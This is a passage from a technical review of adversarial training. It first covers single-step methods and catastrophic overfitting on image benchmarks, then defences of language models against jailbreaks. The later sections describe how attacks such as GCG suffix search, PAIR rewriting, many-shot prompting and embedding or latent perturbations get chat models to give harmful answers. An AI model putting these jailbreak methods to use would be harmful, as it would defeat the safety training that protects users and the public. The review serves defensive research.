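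Their experiments also raise a problem for the curvature explanation. Training with GradAlign collapsed in all three of their runs at radius 16/255, although Andriushchenko and Flammarion had trained successfully at that radius. The penalty may have been too weak. But if gradient alignment stayed high while those networks collapsed, then collapse does not require strong curvature.

### Experiments that would separate them

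The most direct test of the drift explanation would repeat Pan's measurements without label smoothing and compare the current weights just before and just after the collapse. The average gradient over the whole training set, computed with the usual attack, would show whether training pushes the weights towards the collapsed network. A second test would restart training from one healthy checkpoint with many different batch orders. The runs should collapse at widely different times and in different directions if noise is responsible, but move in much the same direction if there is a steady push.

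A learned signal needs a different test because it could be either a cause or a consequence of catastrophic overfitting. Running the random-label test from the self-fitting experiments every 25 batches would show whether the network starts to predict labels from the perturbations before the loss becomes curved and PGD accuracy falls.

Timing alone would not prove cause, so the remaining experiment is to suppress one factor at a time. Zhao and colleagues' penalty on perturbations that resemble the average for their class prevented the collapse at 16/255. Measuring gradient alignment during that training would show whether the penalty had also removed the curvature. If it had, the result would not separate the two explanations. Two cases that would help separate them are a network that predicts labels from perturbations but stays robust because its loss is nearly linear, and one that collapses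 through curvature even though its perturbations contain no usable label information.

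## Whether repaired single-step training matches multi-step training

Someone can choose a training method without knowing what causes the collapse, but they need to know whether repaired single-step training produces models as robust as PGD training does when the network, data and training recipe are the same. The papers that introduced the repairs are a poor guide to this because each used its own recipe.

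### A benchmark with one recipe

Pan and Yao built the FastAT benchmark to remove those differences. They reimplemented about twenty methods in one codebase and trained each with three random seeds, using a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a PreActResNet-18 for Tiny-ImageNet. Every run lasts 100 epochs and uses the same learning-rate schedule, the same random crops and flips, and no extra data. Every run also uses the label smoothing and weight averaging from Pan's experiments.

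Before training, they set aside 1,000 images (2,000 for Tiny-ImageNet). They keep the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on these images and test it with longer PGD attacks, AutoAttack and another strong attack that they helped design. The table gives some of the AutoAttack results at radius 8/255, in per cent, with the standard deviation over seeds.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Minutes, CIFAR-10 |
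|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 44.33 ± 0.08 | 21.44 ± 0.23 | 116 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49 ± 0.15 | 26.90 ± 0.17 | 117 |
| NuAT | 50.10 ± 0.18 | 14.41 ± 3.29 | 49 |
| LIET | 49.99 ± 0.15 | 26.64 ± 0.13 | 43 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89 ± 0.08 | 26.29 ± 0.16 | 44 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.64 ± 0.38 | 26.20 ± 0.26 | 30 |
| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62 | 25.37 ± 0.14 | 94 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41 | 24.86 ± 0.46 | 32 |
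| Random-start FGSM | 43.09 ± 5.33 | 21.42 ± 2.24 | 32 |
| Plain FGSM | 37.28 ± 0.30 | 16.62 ± 0.54 | 33 |
| ELLE | 32.46 ± 25.27 | 21.21 ± 2.37 | 49 |

FGSM-RS-CS is random-start FGSM with an addition that keeps training from changing abruptly. Pan and Yao also helped design LIET, so its high rank needs an independent check.

### Two PGD baselines

Of the 19 methods in the benchmark that use less compute than PGD, 15 score higher than plain PGD on CIFAR-10, though free adversarial training leads by only 0.01 points. None scores higher than PGD with weight averaging. Whether single-step training can match or surpass PGD therefore depends on which version of PGD is the baseline.

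The PGD row with weight averaging is the fairer comparison for the single-step methods. Pan and Yao write that they apply averaging to every method, but they list PGD both with and without it. The six-point difference between the two PGD rows makes sense only if the plain row leaves averaging out. The single-step methods do seem to use averaging, since Pan describes the benchmark's plain FGSM result as rescued by it. Comparing them with unaveraged PGD would give them an advantage that PGD could also have, since averaging adds only about a minute to its training.

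The best single-step methods come very close to the averaged baseline. On CIFAR-10, LIET is half a point behind, or 50 of the 10,000 test images, and takes little more than a third of the time. The spreads are small enough that this difference is probably real, but few users would care about it. On Tiny-ImageNet, LIET leads by 19.88% to 19.77%, no more than the variation between seeds. Pan's later method, which uses a reset, leads by a quarter of a point on CIFAR-100, but Pan chose its penalty weights there after trying eleven combinations, while the PGD baseline had no comparable search.

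On CIFAR-100, LIET is nearly as robust as averaged PGD but classifies only 50.47% of clean images correctly, compared with 57.62%. FGSM-PGI comes closer on clean images, at 56.61%, but on Tiny-ImageNet it needs 18.57 GB of graphics memory, compared with 4.56 GB for FGSM.

The choice of evaluation attack can also change which method scores higher. Under PGD-50 on CIFAR-10, the single-step method LIET scores 55.97% and multi-step averaged PGD scores 54.17%. Under AutoAttack, LIET's score is 6.0 points lower and averaged PGD's is only 3.7 points lower, which puts averaged PGD ahead by about 0.5 points.

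The averaged baseline may be weaker than it could be. PGD training in the benchmark takes 3.5 times as long as FGSM training, which suggests that it uses seven attack steps rather than ten. More steps might widen the gap slightly.

### Averaging, smoothing and selection

The benchmark measures the effect of averaging only for PGD, where it adds 6.2 points on CIFAR-10, 5.5 on CIFAR-100 and 2.7 on Tiny-ImageNet. It doesn't include unaveraged versions of the single-step methods, so how much they gain from averaging is unknown.

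*SORA* provides a rough outside comparison because its experiments use the same network and radius on CIFAR-10 but follow the simpler training set-up of Wong and colleagues. In those experiments, N-FGSM reached 43.96% under AutoAttack, GradAlign 42.49% and PGD-10 46.46%. The results with the benchmark's recipe are higher by 3.8 points for N-FGSM, 5.5 for GradAlign and 4.0 for PGD. The recipe seems to help single-step and multi-step training about equally, much as the fast recipe did in 2020.

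The gap between N-FGSM and multi-step PGD varies little across training recipes. It is 2.7 points in the benchmark, 2.5 in *SORA*, 2.4 in De Palma and colleagues' measurements with a smaller network, and 2.2 in Lin and colleagues' figures. This agreement between four groups is stronger evidence than any single ranking that noise alone does not close the gap on CIFAR-10. The methods that nearly close it, such as LIET and NuAT, also penalise the difference between the outputs for clean and attacked images.

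PGD might again outperform single-step training if it used a similar penalty. TRADES, a multi-step method, penalises the divergence between the output probabilities for clean and adversarial inputs. In *SORA*, TRADES stayed within 0.6 points of PGD-10 for all four networks on both CIFAR datasets, so the penalty may help single-step training more than multi-step training. The benchmark doesn't include TRADES, so it doesn't show how TRADES would perform with averaging.

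Nobody has isolated the effect of label smoothing in this protocol. Pan reduced the smoothing from 0.4 to 0.25 in one CIFAR-100 run and reports that it made no difference. A run with no smoothing would be more informative.

Checkpoint selection matters most for methods that collapse. Under the benchmark's protocol, plain FGSM collapsed around epoch 20 with all three of Pan's seeds. It still scores 37.28% in the benchmark, with a spread of only 0.30 points, whereas it scored 0.00% in *SORA*. The benchmark score is probably higher because selection goes back to a checkpoint from before the collapse affected the average. The clean accuracy of 69.17% fits this explanation, because it is close to what Wong and colleagues got by stopping early. A small spread between seeds therefore doesn't show that the runs avoided collapse.

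Selection can also pick the wrong checkpoint because it relies on PGD-10. One of Pan's collapsed networks had 43.2% accuracy under PGD-10 on the validation images but 7.5% under AutoAttack. The cosine between its FGSM and PGD attack directions was 0.055, so multiplying the selection score by this cosine would have rejected it. This safeguard takes little compute, but it failed on a second collapsed network, whose cosine was still 0.854.

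### What the averages hide

Probably none of ELLE's three runs scored close to their mean AutoAttack accuracy of 32.46 ± 25.27%. If two runs gave the same result, the mean and standard deviation imply that both scored about 47% and the third about 3%. The same calculation for the other measures suggests that the third run had roughly 88% clean accuracy, 47% under PGD-10 and 37% under PGD-50. Such a network looks robust until it is tested with AutoAttack, so selection by PGD-10 accuracy would probably not have rejected it.

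A user of ELLE on CIFAR-10 would thus get either a network about as robust as N-FGSM's or a useless one. The random-start method shows a milder version of this problem. Its score of 43.09 ± 5.33 is consistent with two runs near 46% and one near 37%, plain FGSM's score. On Tiny-ImageNet, Pan lists 8.74 ± 11.65 for N-AAER, which combines N-FGSM and AAER. That result is consistent with one run at 17% and one at 0.5%, the accuracy of random guessing among 200 classes.

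Three seeds are too few to show how often a method fails, as are Pan's four guarded runs. A method with a small spread in the table could still fail on other seeds, and training again would take up much of the time that using a single step saved.

Rankings also change with the dataset. NuAT is the best single-step method on CIFAR-10 and the worst on CIFAR-100. GAT beats N-FGSM on CIFAR-10 with 49.15%, but reaches only 11.33% on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 18.79% for N-FGSM. ELLE trails N-FGSM on CIFAR-10 but matches it on Tiny-ImageNet. Pan and Yao's statement that the rankings are broadly preserved is true of LIET, FGSM-PGI and a few others near the top.

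NuAT's failure on CIFAR-100 seems to be a tuning problem. Pan's method, which uses the same nuclear-norm penalty, scored 11.20% on CIFAR-100 with a penalty weight of 4, and 27.15% with a weight of 1.25 and a stronger second penalty. *SORA* lowers NuAT's weight for datasets with many classes, and there NuAT scored 22.19% on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, the best of the single-step methods. But NuAT was unstable in *SORA* with the same network on CIFAR-10, averaging 18.60% with a spread of 19 points, although it was stable on that dataset in the benchmark.

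Some evidence suggests that the healthy networks' robustness is real. Pan ranked images by whether each network still classified them correctly under AutoAttack, then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Sixteen healthy networks agreed with an average tau of 0.82, while a collapsed network scored 0.39. However, a ranking based only on how hard the clean images are reaches 0.79, so most of the agreement is weak evidence about how the networks resist attacks.

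### Wider networks and harder images

In *SORA*, PGD-10 beat every single-step method under AutoAttack in all eight combinations of network and CIFAR dataset. Its lead over the best single-step method ranged from 0.25 to 2.5 points. *SORA* did not test LIET or FGSM-PGI, so these results may not contradict the near-tie in the benchmark.

Two-step PGD is a more natural comparison for someone with little compute. N-FGSM was 1.0 to 2.6 points more robust than two-step PGD in all eight combinations, though less accurate on clean images.

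More single-step methods failed on a wider network. On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28, random-start FGSM and ZeroGrad both fell to 0.00% under AutoAttack, and NuAT fell to 7.13%. On CIFAR-100, GradAlign averaged 7.74% and ELLE scored under 1%. The SORA group reports that ELLE's penalty often overflowed on these networks. N-FGSM and the SORA method avoided this collapse on both datasets, scoring 1.4 to 2.2 points below PGD-10. On Tiny-ImageNet with the same network, the SORA method scored 14.31% and N-FGSM 16.58%, so the SORA method's fixed settings are not the best everywhere.

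The largest gap appears on PathMNIST, a set of medical images with fine textures and unequal class sizes. These are AutoAttack accuracies in per cent:

| Training | PreActResNet-18 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 1.90 | 9.15 |
| GradAlign | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| ELLE | 34.60 | 36.22 |
| SORA | 35.54 | 38.94 |
| PGD-2 | 40.84 | 42.36 |
| PGD-10 | 50.70 | 48.41 |

Here the second gradient step improves robustness far more than it does on CIFAR, and eight further steps add another 6 to 10 points. SORA avoids collapse, but its robust accuracy is 9 to 15 points lower than PGD-10's, while its clean accuracy is about 7 points higher.

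The other methods used settings developed on standard datasets, which partly explains their poor results. Halving N-FGSM's usual step size raised its PGD-10 accuracy on PathMNIST from 18.84% to 37.08% but lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 48.73% to 39.84%. GradAlign stayed below 9% on PathMNIST at every setting the group tried. Multi-step training can also fail. TRADES with a ResNet-18 scored 18.64% on both clean and attacked images, the same accuracy a network gets by always predicting the most common class.

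There is less evidence for larger images. On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, SORA reached 18.56% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, N-FGSM 15.52% and plain FGSM 0.00%. These results don't show how far single-step methods are from PGD. The FastAT benchmark has no vision transformers and no images larger than 64 by 64 pixels, so its near-tie may not hold for compute-heavy training runs, where savings matter most. On Tiny-ImageNet, GradAlign already takes ten hours, two hours longer than PGD.

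### Larger radii and guaranteed bounds

At radii well above 8/255, where even N-FGSM can collapse, De Palma and colleagues add their guaranteed upper bound on the loss. The idea comes from certified training, a separate line of research that trains networks so that a computer can prove their robustness. The true worst case lies between the attack's loss and the bound:

$$L_{\text{adv}}\;\le\;\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{B}(x,\epsilon)}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\;\le\;L_{\text{IBP}}.$$

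The upper bound comes from interval bound propagation, or IBP. Suppose a unit computes $2x_1-3x_2$ and each input may move up or down by 0.1. Its output can then change by at most $0.2+0.3=0.5$ in either direction. Repeating this through every layer gives a range for each output score, and $L_{\text{IBP}}$ is the loss when the correct class has its lowest score and every other class has its highest. If this bound is low, the loss must also be low everywhere between the image and the end of the FGSM step.

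The ranges widen with every layer, because the method ignores the fact that units depend on the same inputs. For an untrained PreActResNet-18, the IBP loss is more than $10^{10}$ times as large as for a seven-layer network. De Palma and colleagues therefore preferred to multiply the two losses rather than add them:

$$L_{\text{adv}}^{\,1-\alpha}\;L_{\text{IBP}}^{\,\alpha}.$$

With $L_{\text{adv}}=1$, $L_{\text{IBP}}=10^{10}$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the product, called Exp-IBP, is 10, whereas a weighted average would be about $10^9$ and the attack loss would barely affect it. ForwAbs, a variant that needs less compute, adds a penalty on the width of the final ranges. It treats every ReLU as switched on, so it can compute the widths in one extra forward pass by multiplying by the absolute weights at each layer, $\bar\delta^{k}=|W^k|\,\bar\delta^{k-1}$.

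On CIFAR-10 with a PreActResNet-18, both methods prevented N-FGSM's collapse at 20/255 and 24/255. At 24/255 they were more robust than five-step PGD and took less time to train. With the same settings they lost a good deal of robustness at 12/255, and tuning for robustness alone also reduced clean accuracy. Searching for settings separately at each radius would reduce the loss of robustness at 12/255 but use more compute.

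Smaller networks and longer training suit these methods better. De Palma and colleagues trained a seven-layer network for 160 epochs, five times per setting, and tuned the penalties mostly for each radius and dataset. The mean accuracies under AutoAttack, in per cent, were:

| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.76 | 7.13 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
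| N-FGSM with ForwAbs | 37.92 | 17.61 | 14.39 | 4.31 |
| IBP alone | 29.43 | 21.72 | 16.73 | 3.78 |
| PGD-5 | 37.32 | 18.19 | 11.47 | 5.52 |
| PGD-10 | 40.14 | 21.13 | 15.14 | 6.15 |

IBP alone uses no attack, so it cannot suffer catastrophic overfitting. It is clearly more robust than PGD-10 at 24/255, but the two are too close to separate at 16/255. The bounds prove that 16.56% of test images are safe at 24/255, and AutoAttack fails on 16.73%, so the true figure lies between the two. The same bounds cannot prove that any test images are safe for the PGD-trained networks.

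But a classifier that gives every CIFAR-10 image the same label is right 10% of the time under any attack, so none of these networks is very useful at 24/255. At 8/255, where robust accuracy is high enough to matter, IBP alone is more than ten points behind PGD-10. The certified methods also lose their advantage on CIFAR-100, where both PGD versions beat all of them. De Palma and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of classes. With the deeper PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, ELLE was more robust than the certified methods at every radius.

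## Language models: the case that cheap perturbations give real robustness

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for bomb-making instructions. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the harmful answer anyway. As with images, one defence is to attack the model throughout training and teach it to refuse under attack. The main obstacle is that gradient steps, which make attacks on images quick, do not work directly on text.

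### Why attacks on text take so much computation

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can change a pixel's brightness slightly but can't change a token slightly, so a discrete attack has to swap or add whole tokens and search for the best combination. In *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) count the options for an attack that replaces words with near synonyms. A sentence of $m$ words with $n$ substitutes for each has $(n+1)^m$ versions. For 20 words with four substitutes each, that is about 95 trillion. An attacker who can append any 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about $10^{90}$ options.

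The standard search method is greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG. It appends a suffix, usually gibberish, to the harmful request and uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens. It then runs the model on several hundred candidates, keeps the best one and repeats the process from there. A complete attack can take hundreds of thousands of model evaluations.

An embedding attack avoids the search. The first layer of a language model replaces each token $v_i$ with a vector $E(v_i)$, its embedding, and the attack adds a small perturbation to every vector:

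$$E(v_1)+\delta_1,\;\dots,\;E(v_n)+\delta_n,\qquad \|\delta_i\|_2\le\epsilon.$$

Token embeddings can change continuously, so PGD works on them much as it does on pixels. A latent attack does the same to the hidden activations of a later layer. But the perturbed vectors generally match no real tokens, so no user could type the attack.

Training on embedding perturbations is useful only if the robustness carries over to real text, and the size of the perturbation set does not guarantee this. The main study uses radii between 5% and 30% of the average embedding's length. Two embeddings of average length at right angles to each other are 141% of that length apart, so swapping one token for the other would fall far outside the perturbation set. A GCG suffix also adds tokens that the training attack did not perturb.

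### From regulariser to defence

In 2016, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow trained text classifiers on embeddings that they had perturbed with a single gradient step. Their step follows from the same linear argument as FGSM, but with a limit on the l-2 norm:

$$\delta=\epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}.$$

The step keeps the relative sizes of the gradient's components, while FGSM keeps only their signs. Miyato and colleagues meant the technique as a regulariser to make classifiers more accurate on ordinary text, not as a defence. It is still in use; *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (2025) applies it with a radius of 0.01.

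FreeLB (2019) adapted free adversarial training to text. It takes several gradient steps on the embeddings and accumulates the weight gradients that each backward pass also produces. Unlike free training on images, it updates the weights only once, after the last step.

A one-variable regression shows why perturbing the inputs can act as a regulariser. Suppose a model predicts $\theta x$, and training penalises both its error and the change in its prediction when $x$ moves by a fixed $\delta$. Altinisik and colleagues show that the best weight is then

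$$\theta=\frac{\sum_i x_iy_i}{\sum_i (x_i^2+\delta^2)}.$$

The extra $\delta^2$ shrinks the weight, as in ridge regression. With one data point at $x=y=1$ and $\delta=0.5$, the weight falls from 1 to 0.8.

In experiments on sentiment classifiers, embedding perturbations clearly improved generalisation, but training on altered text or augmented data gave better robustness. In 2022, embedding perturbations therefore looked more promising as a regulariser than as a defence.

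### CAT and CAPO

The current claim that embedding attacks can defend chat models comes from Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*. Their first method, CAT, needs three pieces of text for each harmful request $x$ and its training: a harmful answer $\hat y$, a refusal $y$ (always "Sorry, I can't do that") and an ordinary conversation, with a prompt $x_u$ and a reply $y_u$. The attack looks for the perturbation that makes the harmful answer most likely:

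$$\delta=\arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2\le\epsilon}\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta),$$

where $f_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to a reply. Training then minimises

$$-\tfrac12\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)\;+\;\tfrac12\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\;-\;\log f_\theta(y_u\mid x_u).$$

The first term moves the model towards the refusal, and the second moves it away from the harmful answer. The third preserves the model's ability to hold an ordinary conversation. Seven of every eight training examples are ordinary conversations.

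The second term has no lower limit, because a log-probability can fall forever. Xhonneux and colleagues found that it tended to dominate training and produced models that refused harmless requests. They therefore switch it off almost completely once the log-probability reaches a threshold, usually $-5$, or a probability of about 0.7%. R2D2, an earlier method that trains on GCG suffixes, instead uses $-\log(1-f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta))$, which flattens out as the probability approaches zero. Xhonneux and colleagues also tried this version, but could not get a model that was both robust and useful.

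Their second method, CAPO, drops the ordinary conversations and compares the model with its original version $f_{\theta_0}$:

$$\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2,\qquad h=\log\frac{f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(\hat y\mid x)}.$$

With $\beta=0.25$, the target for $h$ is 2, which means that the odds of a refusal over the harmful answer under attack should be $e^2\approx7.4$ times the original model's odds without an attack. Overshooting the target also raises the loss, so training doesn't push refusals as far as possible. This is why CAPO can be trained without examples of normal conversation.

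### Twenty passes instead of 2,570

Both methods use ten attack steps, or 20 forward and backward passes. R2D2 takes five GCG steps at a time. Each step evaluates 513 prompts and runs one backward pass, so the five steps take 2,570 passes, about 128 times as many as an embedding attack.

Xhonneux and colleagues also report that whole training runs take at least 299 times less compute than R2D2. That figure is for CAPO, and part of the difference comes from CAPO's shorter training, which involved attacks on 23,040 harmful examples in total, compared with 64,000 for R2D2. The ratio of 128 is the better measure of the compute saved by changing the attack.

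CAT and CAPO would count as multi-step methods in work on image classifiers, since their attacks take ten steps, as many as PGD-10. They need little compute because they attack embeddings instead of tokens. Using one step would still reduce CAPO from 24 passes per example to 6, by the group's count. It would save only about half of CAT's compute, because most of CAT's training examples involve no attack. All of the group's results use ten steps, except for one small single-step experiment.

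### Success rates before and after training

The group tested each model on 40 harmful requests from the standard HarmBench collection, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points. Besides GCG, they used AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR, which has a second language model repeatedly rewrite the request. The table shows the attack success rates and the percentage of 40 harmless requests that each model answered.

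| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Original | 70 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 100 |
| | CAT | 5 | 5 | 15 | 100 |
| | CAPO | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 100 |
| Phi-3-mini | Original | 25 | 12.5 | 40 | 97.5 |
| | CAT | 5 | 2.5 | 40 | 65 |
| | CAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Mistral 7B | Original | 87.5 | 65 | 90 | 100 |
| | CAT | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 | 100 |
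| Zephyr 7B | Original | 75 | 60 | 87.5 | 100 |
| | CAT | 5 | 0 | 10 | 99 |
| | R2D2 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 42.5 |

(These figures follow the paper's tables, which do not always match its text. The text puts R2D2's rate under PAIR at 40%, and it gives a radius of 0.1 for both Gemma and Phi-3, where the tables list 0.3 for CAT and, for CAPO, 0.1 on Gemma and 0.05 on Phi-3. The Zephyr row carries the label CAPO in the table, but the text describes it as CAT.)

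GCG success fell sharply on every model, although none had seen a GCG suffix in training. R2D2, which trains on GCG suffixes, blocks GCG completely, but PAIR still succeeds against it on 60% of requests, compared with 10% for CAT. Training on embedding perturbations, which no user could type, evidently transferred better to PAIR's rewritten requests than training on real suffixes did.

That transfer is uneven, however. After CAT, PAIR succeeded as often as before against Phi-3 and only slightly less often against Mistral. The best result, CAPO's three zeros on Phi-3, also comes from a small test, and zero successes in 40 attempts are consistent with a true success rate as high as 7%. In a further test, filling the prompt with 64 examples of compliance with harmful requests still worked against that model on 17.5% of requests, down from 85%.

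The trained models lost up to four points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of ten, Zephyr fell from 7.28 to 5.51. Some of the robustness may therefore come from the models becoming worse at answering anything.

### Whether the attack is responsible

Fine-tuning on refusals could make a model more robust without any attack. To check this, Xhonneux and colleagues repeated CAPO's training without the perturbations. GCG's success rate fell by 2.5 points on Gemma and rose by 2.5 points on Phi-3, a change of one request in each case. With the perturbations, it had fallen by 52.5 points on Gemma and 25 on Phi-3. This control is the best evidence in the paper because it shows that the robustness to GCG comes from the embedding attack rather than the extra refusal examples. It does not cover CAT, or the AutoDAN and PAIR attacks.

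The group also found a correlation of 0.99, with a p-value of 0.0075, between the loss under embedding attacks and the loss under GCG. They suggest that embedding attacks could therefore stand in for discrete ones when testing a model. But the two figures are consistent only if the correlation comes from four data points. With four points, the p-value is exactly one minus the correlation, so 0.0075 corresponds to a correlation of 0.9925. A correlation that rounds to 0.99 would have a p-value above 0.06 with three points and about 0.002 or less with five. All the points are also Gemma models trained with CAPO. They support the claim that stronger CAPO training of Gemma improves both kinds of robustness together, but they can't show whether the relationship holds for other models or methods.

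In a third check, the group tested for gradient masking by removing the limit on perturbation size. The embedding attack then drove its loss to zero on every model. The models therefore lack one of the symptoms of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues listed, although masking is still possible inside the perturbation set.

### Perturbing hidden activations

Latent adversarial training moves the attack from the embeddings to a deeper layer. If $H$ is the list of hidden activations at that layer, the objective for a classifier is

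$$L(f_\theta(x),y)+\lambda\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\epsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x;\,H+\Delta),\,y\big),$$

where $f_\theta(x;\,H+\Delta)$ is the output when the perturbed activations replace the original ones. The hope is that deeper layers represent abstract features, so a perturbation there can trigger a failure without anyone having to find a prompt that causes it. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, distinguish this original version, which Casper and colleagues introduced in 2024, from a later targeted one that aims the perturbation at a particular harmful behaviour. The targeted version is close to CAT with the attack in a different place.

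Some of the better evidence for latent training comes from *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026), which used it as a baseline for its own defence, a method that adjusts a model's activations while the model is running. Across thirteen jailbreak attacks, latent training reached a higher peak safety score than that method on three of four models. On the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, the two were about equally safe, but latent training reduced the model's usefulness more. Latent training also had about twice as much training data, so the comparison isn't quite equal.

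Abbas and colleagues attacked versions of Llama 2 7B by removing the direction in the activations that best separates harmful from harmless requests. After the attack, the original model refused 20% of harmful requests, a model trained on embedding attacks refused 38%, and one trained on latent attacks refused 17%. Embedding training therefore made refusal harder to remove, while latent training did not.

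Published set-ups differ in how many gradient steps they take, but very few take just one:

| Training | What it perturbs | Gradient steps |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing classifier | Embeddings | 1 |
| CAT and CAPO | Embeddings | 10 |
| Latent training in He and colleagues | Hidden activations | 8 |
| Latent training in *Trusted Model Environment* | Hidden activations | 8 |
| Latent training in Assogba and colleagues | Hidden activations | 16 |
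| LAPT | Hidden activations | 0 |

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses latent training to stop models from leaking protected information, with a loss much like CAT's. LAPT, from *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025), adds random noise to selected layers, so the perturbation requires no gradient. Vaccine, a 2024 defence, takes a single normalised gradient step on hidden activations, but it is designed to keep later fine-tuning from undoing a model's safety training rather than to block jailbreaks.

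As with images, the reason to use fewer attack steps is to save computation. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate that eight PGD steps account for about two thirds of the computation in latent training, so replacing them with one step would cut the total by more than half. They instead keep all eight steps and reduce the computation in each. They compute the attack on a copy of the model without a quarter of its feed-forward neurons, which reduces the computation per training step by about 20%. Combined with a defence that trains very few parameters, the saving is 29.6%, with a moderate loss of robustness. They tested language models used as classifiers, not chat models.

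### A theory of why the robustness carries over

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, give a mathematical explanation of why training on embeddings could protect against attacks on the input. They study a model much simpler than a chatbot, with a single attention layer that lacks the usual nonlinearity. Its prompt contains $N$ worked examples $(x_i,y_i)$ of a linear rule and one new input, whose output the model has to predict. A matrix $W$ turns each $x_i$ into an embedding $Wx_i$.

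Training perturbs each embedding by up to $\epsilon$. The test attack perturbs the inputs themselves, changing the last $M$ examples by up to $\rho$ each, as a rough counterpart to a jailbreak suffix. Fu and Wang prove that the trained model's error under this attack is at most

$$O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+O(1),$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $W$, which measure how strongly it stretches its input in different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. The training radius appears only in the denominator, so for a given $W$ a larger radius lowers the bound. If every singular value is 1, raising $\epsilon$ from 0 to 1 halves the first term, and raising it to 2 divides it by 17.

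Fu and Wang overstate the result when they write that this clearly explains why training on embeddings works. An upper bound can fall while the error stays the same, and the bound's second term does not shrink at all. A small radius also has almost no effect on the bound unless $\sigma_{\min}$ is small too. With singular values of 1 and $\epsilon=0.05$, the first term falls by less than a thousandth of a per cent. The test attack shifts numbers continuously and never swaps tokens. The proof also replaces the training loss with an upper bound that covers every allowed perturbation, so it cannot show how many gradient steps an attack needs.

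The theorem does make a prediction that one can test, namely that a larger training radius gives more robustness to discrete attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues report this pattern for Gemma, along with a loss of usefulness. (An appendix to their paper describes the trend in the opposite direction, probably by mistake.)

### Improvements on CAT and CAPO

The bound is also high when some singular values of the embedding matrix are very large or the smallest is close to zero. Fu and Wang therefore extend CAT with a penalty on the spread of the singular values and call the result ER-CAT. They tested it on 100 harmful requests with five attempts per jailbreak prompt. Usefulness is the share of comparisons a model wins against an older OpenAI model, so 50% means equal quality. Each cell lists results for the original model, CAT and ER-CAT, in per cent.

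| Model | GCG success | PAIR success | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6 / 12.6 / 16.4 | 64.4 / 7.8 / 16.0 | 76.9 / 36.7 / 65.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6 / 7.4 / 7.6 | 56.0 / 12.2 / 16.2 | 91.0 / 15.8 / 29.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0 / 23.6 / 15.6 | 24.2 / 13.4 / 4.6 | 86.7 / 67.5 / 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2 / 3.4 / 2.4 | 41.8 / 5.0 / 3.8 | 86.0 / 45.7 / 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2 / 20.6 / 16.8 | 46.2 / 15.2 / 13.6 | 91.1 / 77.1 / 74.1 |
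| Gemma 2B | 41.8 / 18.0 / 16.0 | 21.0 / 4.4 / 3.6 | 64.0 / 41.8 / 40.4 |

The CAT figures matter more to the overall case than the ER-CAT figures. A separate group trained six models with CAT, each in 17 minutes or less, and both attacks became less successful on all six. But all six models also became less useful, with usefulness on Mistral falling from 91% to 16%. A model this damaged is less likely to give a useful harmful answer, for reasons that have little to do with robustness.

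ER-CAT is less clearly an improvement. It kept Vicuna much more useful than CAT did, but made Llama 3.1 less useful. Fu and Wang gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.1 in ER-CAT and 0.5 in CAT, and the lower weight alone could explain why Vicuna and Mistral kept more of their usefulness. They saw little change overall when they varied the strength of the new penalty between 0.2 and 1.

*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) changes how training averages over examples and keeps the attack the same. Its method, WARDEN, gives more weight to requests on which the attack works better. Example $i$, with loss $L_i$, gets a weight proportional to $\exp(L_i/T)$, where $T$ adapts during training. When two losses differ by 2, the harder example gets 2.7 times the weight of the easier one at $T=2$ and 55 times at $T=0.5$.

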